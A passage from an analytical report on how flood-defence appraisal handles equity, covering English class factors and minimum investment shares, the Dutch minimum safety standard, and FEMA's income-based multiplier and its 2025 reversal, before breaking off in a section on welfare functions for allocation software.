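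The consultants also found it hard to identify who owned each home, which analysts have to know to apply the class factors correctly. They suggested valuing flood damage to all homes equally, the simpler method that Liscow and Sunstein also describe. Under this method, the three districts tie at $583 per household. It is equivalent to using equity weights of about 0.65 in A, 1.06 in B and 1.94 in C, not far from the 0.5, 1 and 2 that logarithmic utility gives. The method comes this close without income data because, in the example, the damage to a home rises roughly in line with its occupants' consumption.

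The result depends on which homes go into the average. The consultants mentioned averages for a region, a ward, a parish or a postcode area. If each district used its own average, A would still have a benefit of $900 per household and C $300, so nothing would change. The consultants were unsure whether the idea was "a technically and politically robust solution" and asked for more work on it.

Current guidance takes a similar approach to homes that flood too often to be worth repairing. Analysts value them at the regional average market price, so all such homes in a region have the same value, but values still differ between regions.

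### Payment by results from 2011

In 2011 Defra introduced partnership funding, under which the national grant for a scheme depended on its expected results. For households that a scheme would move into a lower risk band, Defra would pay up to 45p per £1 of damage prevented in the most deprived fifth of areas, 30p in the next fifth and 20p elsewhere. It would pay just under 6p per £1 of most other benefits. The government could fund the whole scheme if these sums covered its cost; otherwise, the scheme's promoters had to cut the cost or find other funders.

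A scheme that protected only homes therefore needed benefits of 2.2 times its cost for full funding in the most deprived fifth, but five times its cost in most of the country. To see the effect on the three districts, suppose that each scheme costs $250,000 a year, C is in the most deprived fifth, and A and B both qualify for the lowest rate:

| District | Payment per $1 of benefit | Maximum grant per year | Shortfall per household | Shortfall as a share of consumption |
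|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.20 | $180,000 | $70 | 0.06% |
| B | $0.20 | $110,000 | $140 | 0.23% |
| C | $0.45 | $135,000 | $115 | 0.38% |

The higher rate moves C ahead of B, but A still gets the largest grant. If residents covered the shortfall themselves, those in C would give up more than six times as large a share of their consumption as those in A. In practice much of the money came from councils, local levies and businesses, but poor areas can find it harder to raise money from these sources too.

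### Ranking with minimum shares

Defra abolished the payment rates in October 2025. In its *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy* (2025), the government called the old formula complex and outdated. The formula had required most projects to move homes into a lower risk band, which excluded many projects that reduced risk by less, and it had not counted benefits to homes built after 2012.

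Under the new policy, Defra can pay for all of the cost of refurbishing existing defences. For new or improved defences, it can pay the first £3 million and 90 per cent of the rest. More projects qualify than the budget can cover, so the Environment Agency, which manages the programme, ranks them. It set out the formula in the Environment Agency's *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy guidance* (2026), which it updated on 1 April:

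score = (present value of benefits − present value of costs) / Defra funding

Contributions from other sources reduce the denominator and raise the score. For example, a new flood wall might have benefits of £12 million and costs of £6 million. Defra can pay up to £5.7 million, which gives a score of 6/5.7, or 1.05. If local partners contribute £2 million, Defra pays £4 million and the score rises to 1.5, although the wall is the same.

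Risk Solutions had recommended a similar ratio almost two decades earlier, but with the cost to the public finances as a whole in the denominator, arguing that total public spending is the government's real constraint. A £2 million contribution from a council improves the score under Defra's version but probably would not under the earlier one, since council money is also public money. Defra's version helps its budget go further, but it favours places whose councils and businesses can afford to contribute.

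The policy protects poor areas mainly through minimum shares of investment. At least 20 per cent must go to the most deprived fifth of areas, and at least 40 per cent to the two most deprived fifths together, over both three-year and ten-year periods. Defra's reasons were that deprived communities struggle more to recover from floods and that their share of investment should at least match their share of the population. The Environment Agency's *Tackling flood risk inequality* (2026) adds that they often have fewer resources to prepare and suffer greater disruption during floods.

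The population share is a low standard, because people in deprived areas are more likely to live where it floods. Orasanin and Lorentzon (2026), in *Flood risk and social deprivation*, estimate the number of people at risk in each tenth of English neighbourhoods, ranked by deprivation. Adding up their figures gives these shares:

| Areas | Share of people at flood risk | Minimum share of investment |
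|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 22.7% | 20% |
| Two most deprived fifths | 46.5% | 40% |

If the two most deprived fifths received exactly 40 per cent of the money, spending per person at risk would be about 23 per cent lower there than in the rest of England. A minimum share based on the number of people at risk would be about 23 per cent for the most deprived fifth and 46 per cent for the two together. This would still give everyone at risk the same amount, with nothing extra for those who find it harder to recover.

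About a third of the people at flood risk in coastal neighbourhoods live in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with about 5 per cent in rural neighbourhoods. Coastal schemes can therefore contribute a lot towards the minimum, but rural schemes very little. The policy also reserves 3 per cent of investment over three years, and 4 per cent over ten, for natural flood management, such as planting woodland to slow the flow of water. Consultees told Defra that these projects are mostly in rural areas, so the two goals will usually require different projects.

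The Environment Agency uses the 2025 Index of Multiple Deprivation to decide which areas count. Income and employment each make up 22.5 per cent of the index, and the rest comes from education, health, crime, housing and the local environment. The index is broader than the income data in an equity weight and covers some of the reasons people recover slowly from floods. But it ranks neighbourhoods of 1,000 to 3,000 people, so money spent on poor households in richer neighbourhoods doesn't count towards the minimum.

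The minimums also apply to spending rather than to the protection it buys. If two schemes would protect a poor town equally well but one costs £5 million and the other £8 million, the £8 million scheme contributes more to the target. The cheaper scheme ranks higher, but managers whose programme is about to miss its target have a reason to overlook the ranking.

It is too early to know whether the minimums work. The Environment Agency opened the new system for project proposals only on 1 July 2026, and the first three-year programme runs until March 2029. Projects whose business cases had the necessary approval by 31 March 2026 stay on the old rules, so early spending will partly reflect the old payment rates. Defra plans to review the policy after three years.

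### The class factors today

Defra's class factors are still part of the official guidance. *FCERM projects*, the government's list of supplementary guidance for flood and coastal erosion appraisals, includes the Environment Agency's note *Socio-economic equity and human-related impacts of flooding* (2004), whose web page shows no updates since July 2004. An analyst who uses the factors today relies on a survey from 2001 and Treasury weights from 2003. According to the appraisal manual's section on *The FCERM appraisal guidance, supplementary guidance and related links*, the note is for appraisals that need to include equity. Whether to include it is therefore still largely the analyst's decision, as it was when Risk Solutions found four appraisals using different methods.

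Scotland uses the same factors. The Scottish Government's *Flood protection appraisals* refers analysts to Defra's 2004 note and repeats its test that weighting should be "necessary and practical". An analyst has to justify leaving out the weights if doing so could harm a particular group. Scotland puts these instructions in the main chapter on economic impacts, directly after the advice on valuing homes. In England's manual, the chapter on the same subject, *Identify, quantify and value impacts*, does not mention equity weights.

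Other English rules have distributional effects that are easy to miss. Under the Environment Agency's *FCERM appraisal technical guidance*, released in 2022 and last updated in August 2024, analysts choose between designs using money values alone. They have to record the winners and losers in a table, but the table doesn't change the totals. They also can't use the benefits in an economically stronger stretch of coast or river to justify spending on a weaker one. If a rich town and a poor village would share a defence but count as separate stretches, the benefits to the village alone have to justify the cost of its part.

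The level of protection also depends on property values. To improve a defence beyond the 1-in-75 standard, up to 1 in 200, the extra benefits have to be more than three times the extra cost. Beyond 1 in 200, they have to be more than five times the cost. Suppose the three districts already have 1-in-75 protection, and raising it to 1 in 200 would cost $200,000 a year in each. With the losses per household from the original example, the extra benefits are:

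| District | Extra avoided damage per year | Ratio to extra cost | Standard under the English rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $750,000 | 3.75 | 1 in 200 |
| B | $458,000 | 2.29 | 1 in 75 |
| C | $250,000 | 1.25 | 1 in 75 |

The improvement would be worth its cost in all three districts, but only A would get it. The high threshold is a reasonable way to stop one place from using money that would do more good elsewhere. But when benefits are unweighted, it also exposes people with cheaper homes to more frequent floods.

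The rule for homes that flood repeatedly has a similar effect. The Environment Agency caps the damage it counts for a home at the home's market value. In its example, a £100,000 home suffers £35,000 of damage about once every ten years. Ignoring discounting, that adds up to £350,000 over a century, but only £100,000 counts. If the home were worth £300,000, then £300,000 of the same damage would count. A newer adjustment is more even-handed. According to *Frequently flooded properties and write off in FCERM appraisal*, analysts reduce the yearly damage to such homes by factors that do not vary with property age, property type or social class.

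### The Dutch minimum

Since 2017, Dutch law has set a standard for each stretch of the country's main dikes, dunes and dams. By 2050, nobody living behind these defences should have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. Engineers turn this limit into a maximum probability of flooding:

P = (1/100,000) / [m × (1 − e)]

Here m is the share of the people present who would die in the flood, and e is the share of residents who would leave in time. If 1 per cent of those present would die and 70 per cent of residents would leave in time, the dike may fail at most once in 300 years on average. If 2 per cent would die and nobody could leave, the limit is once in 2,000 years. People in deep polders with little warning therefore get stronger dikes than people on higher ground, so that everyone has the same minimum level of safety.

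The government then sets a stricter standard wherever benefit-cost analysis supports one, or where a single flood could kill many people. The standards fall into classes from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year, with 1 in 1,000,000 for the defences protecting the Borssele nuclear power station. These are the probabilities at which the dike's manager must start planning improvements. The maximum allowed probability is usually about three times as high.

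A simplified calculation shows how the two parts of the system interact. Let D be the total loss in a flood, and suppose that strengthening a dike costs k × ln(1/P) a year, so that every halving of the probability costs the same amount. The planner minimises the cost of the dike plus the expected loss:

k × ln(1/P) + P × D

The minimum is at P = k/D, so doubling the potential loss D halves the acceptable probability of a flood. Let k be $30,000, so that each halving of the probability costs about $20,800 a year. Suppose also that each household in the three districts has two members, nobody could leave in time, and 2 per cent of residents would die in a flood. Each death counts as a loss of $5 million. The table adds a village of 50 households with the same incomes as C, behind a dike that costs just as much to strengthen.

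| Place | Best standard, counting property only | Best standard, counting property and deaths | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| B | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Village | 1 in 50 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 2,000 |

If only property counts, A is three times as safe as C, and the legal minimum raises protection in both B and C. Dutch analysts also put a money value on deaths. Because that value is the same for everyone, protection levels in the three districts become much more similar, and all are well above the minimum. The minimum then raises protection only in the village, where too few people live to justify a strong dike on benefit-cost grounds.

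A legal minimum of this kind therefore mainly protects people in thinly populated places, whatever their income. Raising the village's standard from 1 in 380 to 1 in 2,000 would cost about $50,000 a year and prevent losses worth about $24,000. The project would fail a benefit-cost test and fall far short of the English threshold. The Dutch rule requires it because every resident has the same claim to basic safety, however few people live behind the dike.

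### What weights, quotas and minimum standards achieved

England's class factors had little effect on the decisions that Risk Solutions examined, because only one of the four appraisals adjusted its benefits. The 2011 payment rates gave poor areas almost the same relative advantage: 45p against 20p, or 2.25 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1 for class DE over class AB. But the payment rates were part of the grant formula, so they affected every scheme that applied under it. For an agency building a ranking program, whether a weight is optional or automatic may matter more than its exact value.

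Minimum shares for poor areas avoid the double counting of 2004, because a weight that moves more poor areas up the list only makes the minimum easier to reach. But a minimum has no effect if the ranking would have sent at least that much money to poor areas anyway, and England's minimums are lower than poor areas' share of the people at risk.

Flood risk in England is still unequal after two decades of rules meant to help. Orasanin and Lorentzon measure this with a concentration index that runs from −0.9, if everyone at risk lived in the most deprived areas, to 0.9, if they all lived in the least deprived. The national figure is −0.08 for people at high or medium risk and −0.09 for those at low risk, and it reaches −0.39 for people at low risk from rivers and the sea in coastal neighbourhoods. These figures don't show that the rules failed, because poor areas might have been worse off without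 them and the index also depends on where people can afford to live. Changes in the data also make comparisons over time difficult. The latest national assessment counted 88 per cent more properties at high risk from rivers and the sea than the previous one, partly because of better data and models.

The Dutch standard gives each resident the strongest guarantee because it limits the risk of death for every person behind the main defences, not only the average risk for a group. It does not protect against financial ruin, so a poor household can still lose everything it owns in a flood that kills nobody. It also covers only the main defences against the sea, rivers and large lakes. A similar minimum for dikes in England would not help most of the 11.3 million people at flood risk, because about 9.3 million of them live in areas where heavy rain can overwhelm the drains, compared with 3 million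 in areas at risk from rivers and the sea.

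## Flood and water appraisal in the United States

American law has required a benefit-cost test for federal flood works since 1936, and for most of that time agencies have counted every dollar equally. But in 2024, FEMA added an income-based multiplier to the spreadsheet local governments use to show that a flood project is worth its cost. Less than a year later, the White House revoked the guidance that supported the multiplier.

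### The 1936 Act and the Harvard Water Program

The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed the federal government to pay for flood works if their benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded their costs. An agency could therefore count the gains of private landowners downstream as well as any money the government would recover. The Act didn't require agencies to give each dollar of benefit equal weight, but they did so by adding the benefits up. A second condition, that people's "lives and social security" would otherwise suffer, had much less influence on how agencies appraised projects.

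In the mid-1950s, economists, engineers and political scientists at Harvard University began a joint project on the planning of dams and levees, the Harvard Water Program. Its leader, the political scientist Arthur Maass, thought the usual test too narrow, because Congress often wanted water projects to help particular regions or groups. In the group's 1962 book, *Design of Water-Resource Systems*, the economist Stephen Marglin explained how to treat redistribution as an objective of its own. Let E be a plan's total net benefit and R the part that goes to the group the legislature wants to help. The planner can maximise E while requiring R to reach a set level, or can maximise

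E + λR

where λ is the amount of total benefit that society would give up to move one more dollar to the group. This is the same as giving the group's dollars an equity weight of 1 + λ. If the legislature wants to help district C, its scheme beats A's once λ is above 2.

Maass argued in 1966 that the political process could set the trade-off, with the executive proposing it and the legislature approving it. That would answer the complaint that officials have no right to choose weights. But it requires legislators to consider how much total benefit they are giving up for each group, and Congress usually authorises water projects in large bills that cover many places.

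### Several accounts, one objective

In 1973 the Water Resources Council, which coordinated the federal water agencies, adopted standards with two objectives, national economic development and environmental quality. Planners reported each plan's effects in four accounts, one for each objective and the others for regional development and social well-being. If a factory moved from one state to another because of a levee, the regional account showed a gain and the national account might show none. The social account covered changes in the distribution of real income. The four accounts gave decision-makers more information than a single benefit-cost ratio, but no rate for trading off entries in different accounts.

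The Reagan administration replaced the standards in 1983 with guidelines that put national economic development first, consistent with protecting the environment. The guidelines kept the four accounts, renaming social well-being "other social effects", but required only the economic account. Planners had to recommend the plan with the largest net economic benefit unless the head of their department granted an exception. If a wall on one bank of a river would protect A and an equally expensive wall on the other bank would protect C, they would recommend the wall for A, regardless of what they had recorded in the social account.

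In 2007, Congress ordered a revision of the 1983 document and asked for methods that reflect the value of projects for low-income communities. The government published new principles in 2013 and detailed guidelines in 2014. These formally replaced the 1983 document, but each agency still had to write its own procedures, and in 2020 Congress directed the Army to finish its own.

### The Army Corps rule of December 2024

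The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers published its procedures in December 2024, 17 years after the original order. Planners are to maximise "net public benefits" and document them as economic, environmental and social. They can express a benefit in money, in another unit or in words.

Many people who commented on the draft asked how planners should compare benefits that have no money value with those that do, and several thought the process too subjective. The Army had asked for advice on tools for assessing trade-offs and on when to use multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each plan on several criteria and combines the scores with chosen weights, but it received none on either point. It said it would review its existing guidance after publishing the rule. Without a common method, two planning teams could agree on every effect of a plan and still disagree about whether to recommend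 it. English appraisals had a similar problem before 2007, when they differed in how they handled equity.

One commenter wanted the federal objective to include "remedying past inequities". The Army refused because the 2007 law that defines the objective does not contain the phrase. Environmental justice is still one of the rule's guiding principles, which planners consider, but this is weaker than including it in the objective, which they have to maximise.

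The rule treats the treaty rights of Tribal Nations differently. One Tribal Nation objected to describing these rights as benefits, arguing that they are law and that planners have no authority to weigh them against anything. In response to such comments, the Army strengthened the text on treaty rights and acknowledged that benefits to Tribes are separate from public benefits. If planners follow the Nation's reasoning, a treaty right is a constraint that no amount of avoided damage elsewhere can outweigh.

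The Army also told commenters that federal budget decisions are separate from the rule. The Corps could therefore recommend a plan for its social benefits, and the government could still choose to fund other projects instead.

The rule took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office. It covers new studies and existing ones that had not yet reached a draft environmental impact statement. The new administration soon withdrew other federal guidance on equity in appraisal, so an analyst should check the current regulations before relying on the rule.

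### How FEMA calculated its multiplier

FEMA mostly pays for projects that states and local governments propose, such as raising homes above flood level or buying and demolishing them. A project normally needs a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1 to qualify. FEMA relaxed this threshold for some projects in the 2022 grant round, according to its *Resources to Support Benefit-Cost Analysis*. A lower threshold works like a weight, since accepting a ratio of 0.8 has the same effect as multiplying the benefits by 1.25 and keeping the threshold at 1.

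In February 2022, FEMA and the White House Office of Management and Budget set up a working group on equity weights, which recommended a formula that December. FEMA first applied it in May 2024 to census tracts. According to FEMA's *Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024), published that November, the agency then switched to block groups, the smaller areas into which the census divides tracts:

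multiplier = (national median household income / block group's median household income)^1.4

The toolkit, as FEMA calls its spreadsheet, applied the formula in five steps:

1. Find the block group of each building that the project would protect. A project that covers several block groups can have several multipliers.
2. Look up the median household income there. If the margin of error is more than half the estimate, use the income of the census tract instead, or of the county if the tract's figure is also too uncertain.
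3. Calculate the multiplier and round it to one decimal place.
4. Raise any result below 1.0 to 1.0, and reduce any result above 3.7 to 3.7.
5. Multiply the building's floor area by its replacement cost per square foot and by the multiplier.

FEMA's example is a 2,000-square-foot building in Dearborn Heights, Michigan. The median income in the block group was $53,611 in 2022, compared with $75,149 nationally. The ratio of national to local income is 1.40, and raising it to the power 1.4 gives a weight of 1.6. This weight raises the building's value from $200,000, at $100 per square foot, to $320,000.

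The next table applies the method to the same building in areas with different incomes. The ratios follow FEMA's simplified illustration, in which a project costs $775,411 and its only benefit is to avoid replacing the building.

| Median household income | Multiplier | Building value | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,149 or more | 1.0 | $200,000 | 0.26 |
| $53,611 | 1.6 | $320,000 | 0.41 |
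| $35,000 | 2.9 | $580,000 | 0.75 |
| $30,000 | 3.6 | $720,000 | 0.93 |
| $2,579 (the lowest) | 3.7 | $740,000 | 0.95 |

None of these projects would pass on building value alone, but most real projects have other benefits, such as preventing damage to contents and avoiding the cost of temporary housing. The multiplier could determine whether a cheaper project passes. If raising the building in Dearborn Heights cost $300,000, the multiplier would increase the ratio from 0.67 to 1.07.

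Many smaller projects didn't need the multiplier, so it mattered mainly for larger ones. For buyouts up to $775,411, FEMA accepted a standard, pre-calculated benefit instead of a full analysis. It also let applicants with projects under $1 million explain the benefits in a written narrative.

The rule about margins of error protects the calculation from unreliable estimates based on small samples, but it can hide a poor neighbourhood. Suppose a survey estimates a block group's median income at $30,000, plus or minus $18,000, and the surrounding tract's at $50,000. The margin is 60 per cent of the block group's estimate, so FEMA would use the tract's income and the multiplier would fall from 3.6 to 1.8. FEMA acknowledges that the rule can sacrifice accuracy for precision.

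### Why FEMA weighted only buildings

FEMA's *Interim Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) explains why the multiplier applied to so little. Many of the other standard values in the toolkit were already averages, which the working group regarded as implicitly weighted. That reasoning is sound, since an average is the same for everyone. The group thought the remaining values were too complicated to take apart and reweight.

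However, the toolkit's default replacement cost, $100 per square foot, is also the same for everyone. If the national median is B's $60,000, C's multiplier is 2.6. If homes in B and C are the same size and applicants keep the default, preventing the same physical damage has the same unweighted value in both districts, and the multiplier makes it worth 2.6 times as much in C. If the formula were applied to residents' actual losses, C's scheme would be worth only 1.44 times as much as B's. The overcorrection is smaller if homes in C are smaller or if applicants enter local costs.

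Rented homes raise a further problem because FEMA multiplied the value of the landlord's building by a factor based on neighbourhood incomes but left the tenant's belongings unweighted. In an area where most people rent from richer landlords, this increased the value of the landlords' gains but not the tenants'. England's 2004 note avoided this by using the owner's social class for the building and the occupier's for the contents. FEMA's method needed no information about owners, which made it much easier to automate.

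### The floor and the cap

FEMA set the floor at 1.0 because the formula alone would give buildings in areas richer than the national median a multiplier below 1, and some projects there would stop qualifying. In the three-district example, district A's multiplier would be 0.4 without the floor. If two thirds of the avoided damage is to buildings, A's weighted total would be $540,000, so a scheme costing $600,000 a year would fail the test even though it would save residents $900,000.

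The floor is reasonable for a test that decides only which projects may apply. FEMA didn't rank eligible projects by their ratios. Each state set its own priorities, and FEMA tried to follow them. The floor would be a mistake in a system that ranked projects:

| | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total with the floor | $900,000 | $550,000 | $620,000 | A |
| Weighted total without the floor | $540,000 | $550,000 | $620,000 | C |

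FEMA expected the floor to make more projects eligible without penalising any. It penalises none at the eligibility test, but more eligible projects then compete for the same budget. The multiplier had no effect after that test, so C's project could qualify with it and still come last on the state's list.

The cap dealt with extremely low incomes. The poorest block group had a median of $2,579, which gives a multiplier of 112.3. The $200,000 building would count as $22.5 million, so a project to protect it could cost almost that much and still pass. FEMA's November report gives the resulting benefit-cost ratio as 62.4, but the stated cost of $775,411 gives a ratio of 29. The higher figure matches the $360,000 cost that FEMA used in the May report.

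In May, FEMA chose a cap of 3.7 by assuming that the multipliers were roughly normally distributed, a strange assumption for numbers that ranged from below 1 to above 100. In November, it counted them directly and found that the cap affected 4 per cent of block groups, containing 3 per cent of the population. Under the cap, everyone in an area with a median income below about $29,500 got the same multiplier.

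Even with the cap, the method allowed inefficient projects. If all the benefits were to buildings, a project in the poorest areas could pass with an unweighted ratio of 0.27, so taxpayers would spend $3.70 for every dollar of avoided damage. On Harberger's figures, residents would do as well with cash once the ratio falls to two thirds. Areas with a median income below about $56,000 had multipliers above 1.5, which allowed some projects with ratios below two thirds to pass. FEMA could have excluded these projects with a minimum unweighted ratio.

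### Two meanings of 1.4

FEMA calls the exponent of 1.4 the elasticity of marginal utility of income, and adds that it can be interpreted as a measure of society's aversion to income inequality. Both readings give the same multiplier, but the first is a factual claim about how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as income rises, while the second describes a moral or political attitude that may include extra concern for the worse off.

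Suppose that well-being follows the standard formula with an elasticity η below 1, and that a prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse off with the Atkinson formula and its parameter γ. The exponent on income is then

η + γ(1 − η)

An η of 0.5 and a γ of 1.8 give 1.4, and so does an η of 1.4 under the utilitarian formula alone, with no priority for the worse off. Two officials could therefore agree on every multiplier in the toolkit for incompatible reasons.

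If new research showed that η was 1.0, an official who regarded FEMA's value of 1.4 as an estimate of η would reduce the multiplier in Dearborn Heights from 1.6 to 1.4. An official who regarded that value as the public's aversion to inequality could keep the multiplier at 1.6. The first reading fits FEMA's method better, because FEMA cited evidence on elasticity, including happiness surveys and people's choices about insurance.

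### The reversal in 2025

On 9 November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, which covers regulations, and Circular A-94, which covers spending programmes such as FEMA's grants. Both revisions allowed equity weights. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new A-4 applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to the remaining final regulations from January 2025. The office rescinded the new A-4 in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 text.

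On 8 April 2025, the office's director, Russell Vought, also revoked the 2023 version of A-94 with immediate effect and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The document's single paragraph gives no reasons and doesn't mention weights. Under the 1992 circular, agencies should analyse and discuss significant distributional effects alongside the main result, but the circular includes no equity weights. It also exempts water projects planned under the 1983 guidelines, so the change affected FEMA's grants more directly than the Corps's own studies.

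Returning to the older circular also raised the discount rate, which reduces the value of future benefits and costs, from 3.1 to 7 per cent. A dollar a year for 50 years is worth $25.25 today at 3.1 per cent and $13.80 at 7 per cent. *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*, from ASFPM, the American association of floodplain managers, notes that one aim of the 2023 circular was to help underserved communities show that their projects were cost-effective.

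A higher discount rate reduces everyone's benefits by the same proportion, but it can still exclude only the poor. Suppose each of the three schemes costs $7.5 million at the start and lasts 50 years, with two thirds of the avoided damage to buildings. The benefit-cost ratios are:

| Discount rate and multiplier | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1%, no multiplier | 3.03 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 3.1%, FEMA's multiplier | 3.03 | 1.85 | 2.09 |
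| 7%, FEMA's multiplier | 1.66 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 7%, no multiplier | 1.66 | 1.01 | 0.55 |

At 7 per cent, the schemes in A and B qualify with or without the multiplier, but C's qualifies only with it. C's scheme fails first because its cheaper homes had already given it the lowest ratio.

The change also applied to projects already in progress. FEMA (2025) required the 7 per cent rate for every hazard mitigation project it had not awarded by 8 April, including those it was funding in phases. A town could therefore have designed a project to pass the 2024 test and then had to submit it under the 2025 one.

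It is less clear whether FEMA kept the multiplier. FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, the agency's main page on the subject, announces the new discount rate but doesn't mention the multiplier. In June 2025, NEMA's *Ready Nation Policy 06.27.25* (2025), a newsletter from an association of emergency managers, reported that FEMA was working to align all aspects of its benefit-cost analysis with the new guidance, on the orders of the Department of Homeland Security. This suggests that FEMA intended to remove the multiplier, but doesn't prove that the agency did so. In September 2025, FEMA's list of resources still included the interim report on the weights, but this is weak evidence that the multiplier remained in use, because the list also included the policy that had adopted the abandoned 3.1 per cent rate.

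FEMA records changes to the toolkit in release notes on its page *News and Notes About Benefit-Cost Analysis*. An applicant can also check whether the current version still applies a multiplier by entering an address in a low-income block group, since the 2024 version displayed the multiplier beside the building value.

### Arguments for and against FEMA's version

Supporters liked the multiplier partly because it was automatic. In 2024, ASFPM's *FEMA Streamlines Benefit-Cost Analysis in Hazard Mitigation Grant Programs* described it as one of several simplifications, since the toolkit adjusted the result without extra work by the applicant. This helps small towns that can't afford an economist. Automatic application also prevents the multiplier from going unused, which could happen with England's optional class factors.

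The more basic defence of weights is that dollars are a poor measure of how much a flood harms different people. Equitable Growth argued in November 2025, after the reversal, that weights put everybody's welfare on "a level playing field". FEMA's weights did this only partly. Because of the floor, they counted a dollar equally in a block group with a median income of $80,000 and in one with $240,000. Without the floor, the formula would have counted it 4.7 times as much in the first.

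Many critics of the 2023 circulars objected to weights in general, not to FEMA's formula. Their argument that legislatures should handle redistribution is weaker here than for most spending, because Congress has instructed FEMA to treat small, poor communities more favourably. But the instruction also supports the critics in one way, because Congress defined those communities and gave them a higher federal share, which is easier to see and debate than the exponent FEMA chose and put in a lookup table.

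The New York City study found higher ratios in richer census tracts, so projects there would be more likely to pass an unweighted eligibility test. Before the multiplier existed, *The Cost of Cost-Effectiveness* (Miller, Clancy and colleagues, 2023), written for the Department of Homeland Security, examined ways to expand equity in FEMA's grants. A multiplier corrects for low building values, but it can't help a town that never applies or can't pay its share of the cost.

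### The 2026 grant round

The Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme, or BRIC, has been one of FEMA's main sources of money for such projects. FEMA tried to end it in 2025 and cancelled its awards from 2020 to 2023, calling it "politicized" and wasteful. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, twenty states sued, and in December 2025 a federal court barred FEMA from terminating the programme. FEMA opened a new round in March 2026 with $1 billion, including $757 million for a national competition, according to its slides for applicants, *Fiscal Years 2024 & 2025 Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026).

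Cost-effectiveness is still only an entry requirement. Reviewers then score each eligible project out of 100, using FEMA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities National Competition* (2026):

| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Readiness for construction | 30 |
| Building codes | 20 |
| Risk reduction, as described in the application | 20 |
| Applicant has never won before | 15 |
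| Plans for managing the work | 10 |
| Small impoverished community | 5 |

A project with a benefit-cost ratio of 5 gets no more points than one with a ratio of 1. The only criterion that depends directly on income is worth 5 points, and readiness can easily outweigh it. A project with a nearly complete design gets 30 points for readiness, while one with an early concept gets 5. If town A can afford to hire engineers before it applies and town C can't, A leads by 25 points on readiness and C gets back only 5 for its low income. The 15 points for new applicants may help C more, but a rich town that has never won before gets them too.

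The definition of a small impoverished community is also narrow. The jurisdiction must have at most 3,000 people and an average income per person of no more than 80 per cent of the national figure. A poor district inside a large city doesn't qualify, because the test applies to the whole jurisdiction. If C were a separate town of 1,000 households with three people in each, it would be exactly at the population limit.

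Qualifying also changes who pays. The federal government usually covers 75 per cent of a project, but up to 90 per cent in a small impoverished community. If residents had to pay the local share of a $7.5 million scheme themselves, the effect would be:

| | Local share per household | Share of a year's consumption in A | Share of a year's consumption in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government pays 75% | $1,875 | 1.6% | 6.3% |
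| Federal government pays 90% | $750 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

*Equity Implications of Federal-Local Cost-Sharing in Flood Buyouts* (2026) models governments and homeowners to study this problem for buyouts. It finds that near-equal outcomes would require a federal share of at least 85 per cent, which would be expensive to offer everywhere. Directing extra money to where it most reduces inequality could achieve the same result for much less. The model predicted the share of eligible households that would move to within 16 per cent of the actual rates in four American buyout programmes. For example, it predicted 9.1 per cent on Staten Island after Hurricane Sandy, where the true figure was 8.2. This is a reasonable test of the model's participation predictions, but not of the 85 per cent figure, which also depends on how the model defines equity.

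## Putting the distributional rule into an optimiser or a learned allocator

FEMA's multiplier changed one number in a spreadsheet, and officials still chose among the projects that passed. Software that makes the choice itself needs a distributional rule it can compute. The designer can put the rule in the objective function, in a constraint, or in the training of a model whose predictions inform the decision. The same ethical intention can produce different allocations depending on where the designer puts the rule.

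### One formula from the sum to maximin

A common choice for the objective is the weighted power mean:

M = (w₁v₁^q + … + wₙvₙ^q)^(1/q)

Here vᵢ is what person i gets, the weights w add up to 1, and q is a number no greater than 1 that sets how much priority goes to people with less. At q = 1 the formula is a weighted average, which is the utilitarian rule. As q approaches 0 it becomes the Nash product, v₁^w₁ × … × vₙ^wₙ. As q falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest value matters, which is maximin. Alpha-fairness and the Atkinson formula rank outcomes in the same way when α or γ equals 1 − q.

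The outer power, 1/q, converts the score back into units of well-being. For two equally weighted people with well-being of 64 and 16, the score is 40 at q = 1, 36 at q = ½, 32 at q = 0 and 25.6 at q = −1, and it approaches 16 as q falls further. The score of 36 is Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent for the square root.

*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* covers two other families as well. The Kolm family uses exponentials instead of powers:

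M = (1/q) × ln(w₁e^(qv₁) + … + wₙe^(qvₙ)), with q below 0

If everyone's well-being rises by the same amount, so does this score. The choice of zero point on the well-being scale, which caused problems for the Atkinson formula, therefore doesn't affect its ranking. The ranking does depend on the size of the unit, so an analyst who doubles every well-being figure has to halve q to keep the same ranking.

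The Gini family weights people by rank, like the earlier rule with weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the worst off to the best off. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists special cases that include maximin, which gives the lowest position a weight of 1 and the rest 0, and a version that replaces the zeros with a very small number. The second version still counts gains to everyone else, so it breaks the ties that maximin leaves.

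### Two places and four applicants

Suppose a clinic has two places and four applicants, who would gain 8, 4, 2 and 2 units of well-being. The program sets each applicant's chance of a place, and v is the expected gain, which is the chance times the gain. The best chances have a simple form:

chance = λ × (weight × gain^q)^(1/(1−q)), up to a maximum of 1

The program chooses λ so that the chances add up to the number of places. With equal weights, the results are:

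| q | α | Chances for the applicants who would gain 8, 4, 2 and 2 | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 12 |
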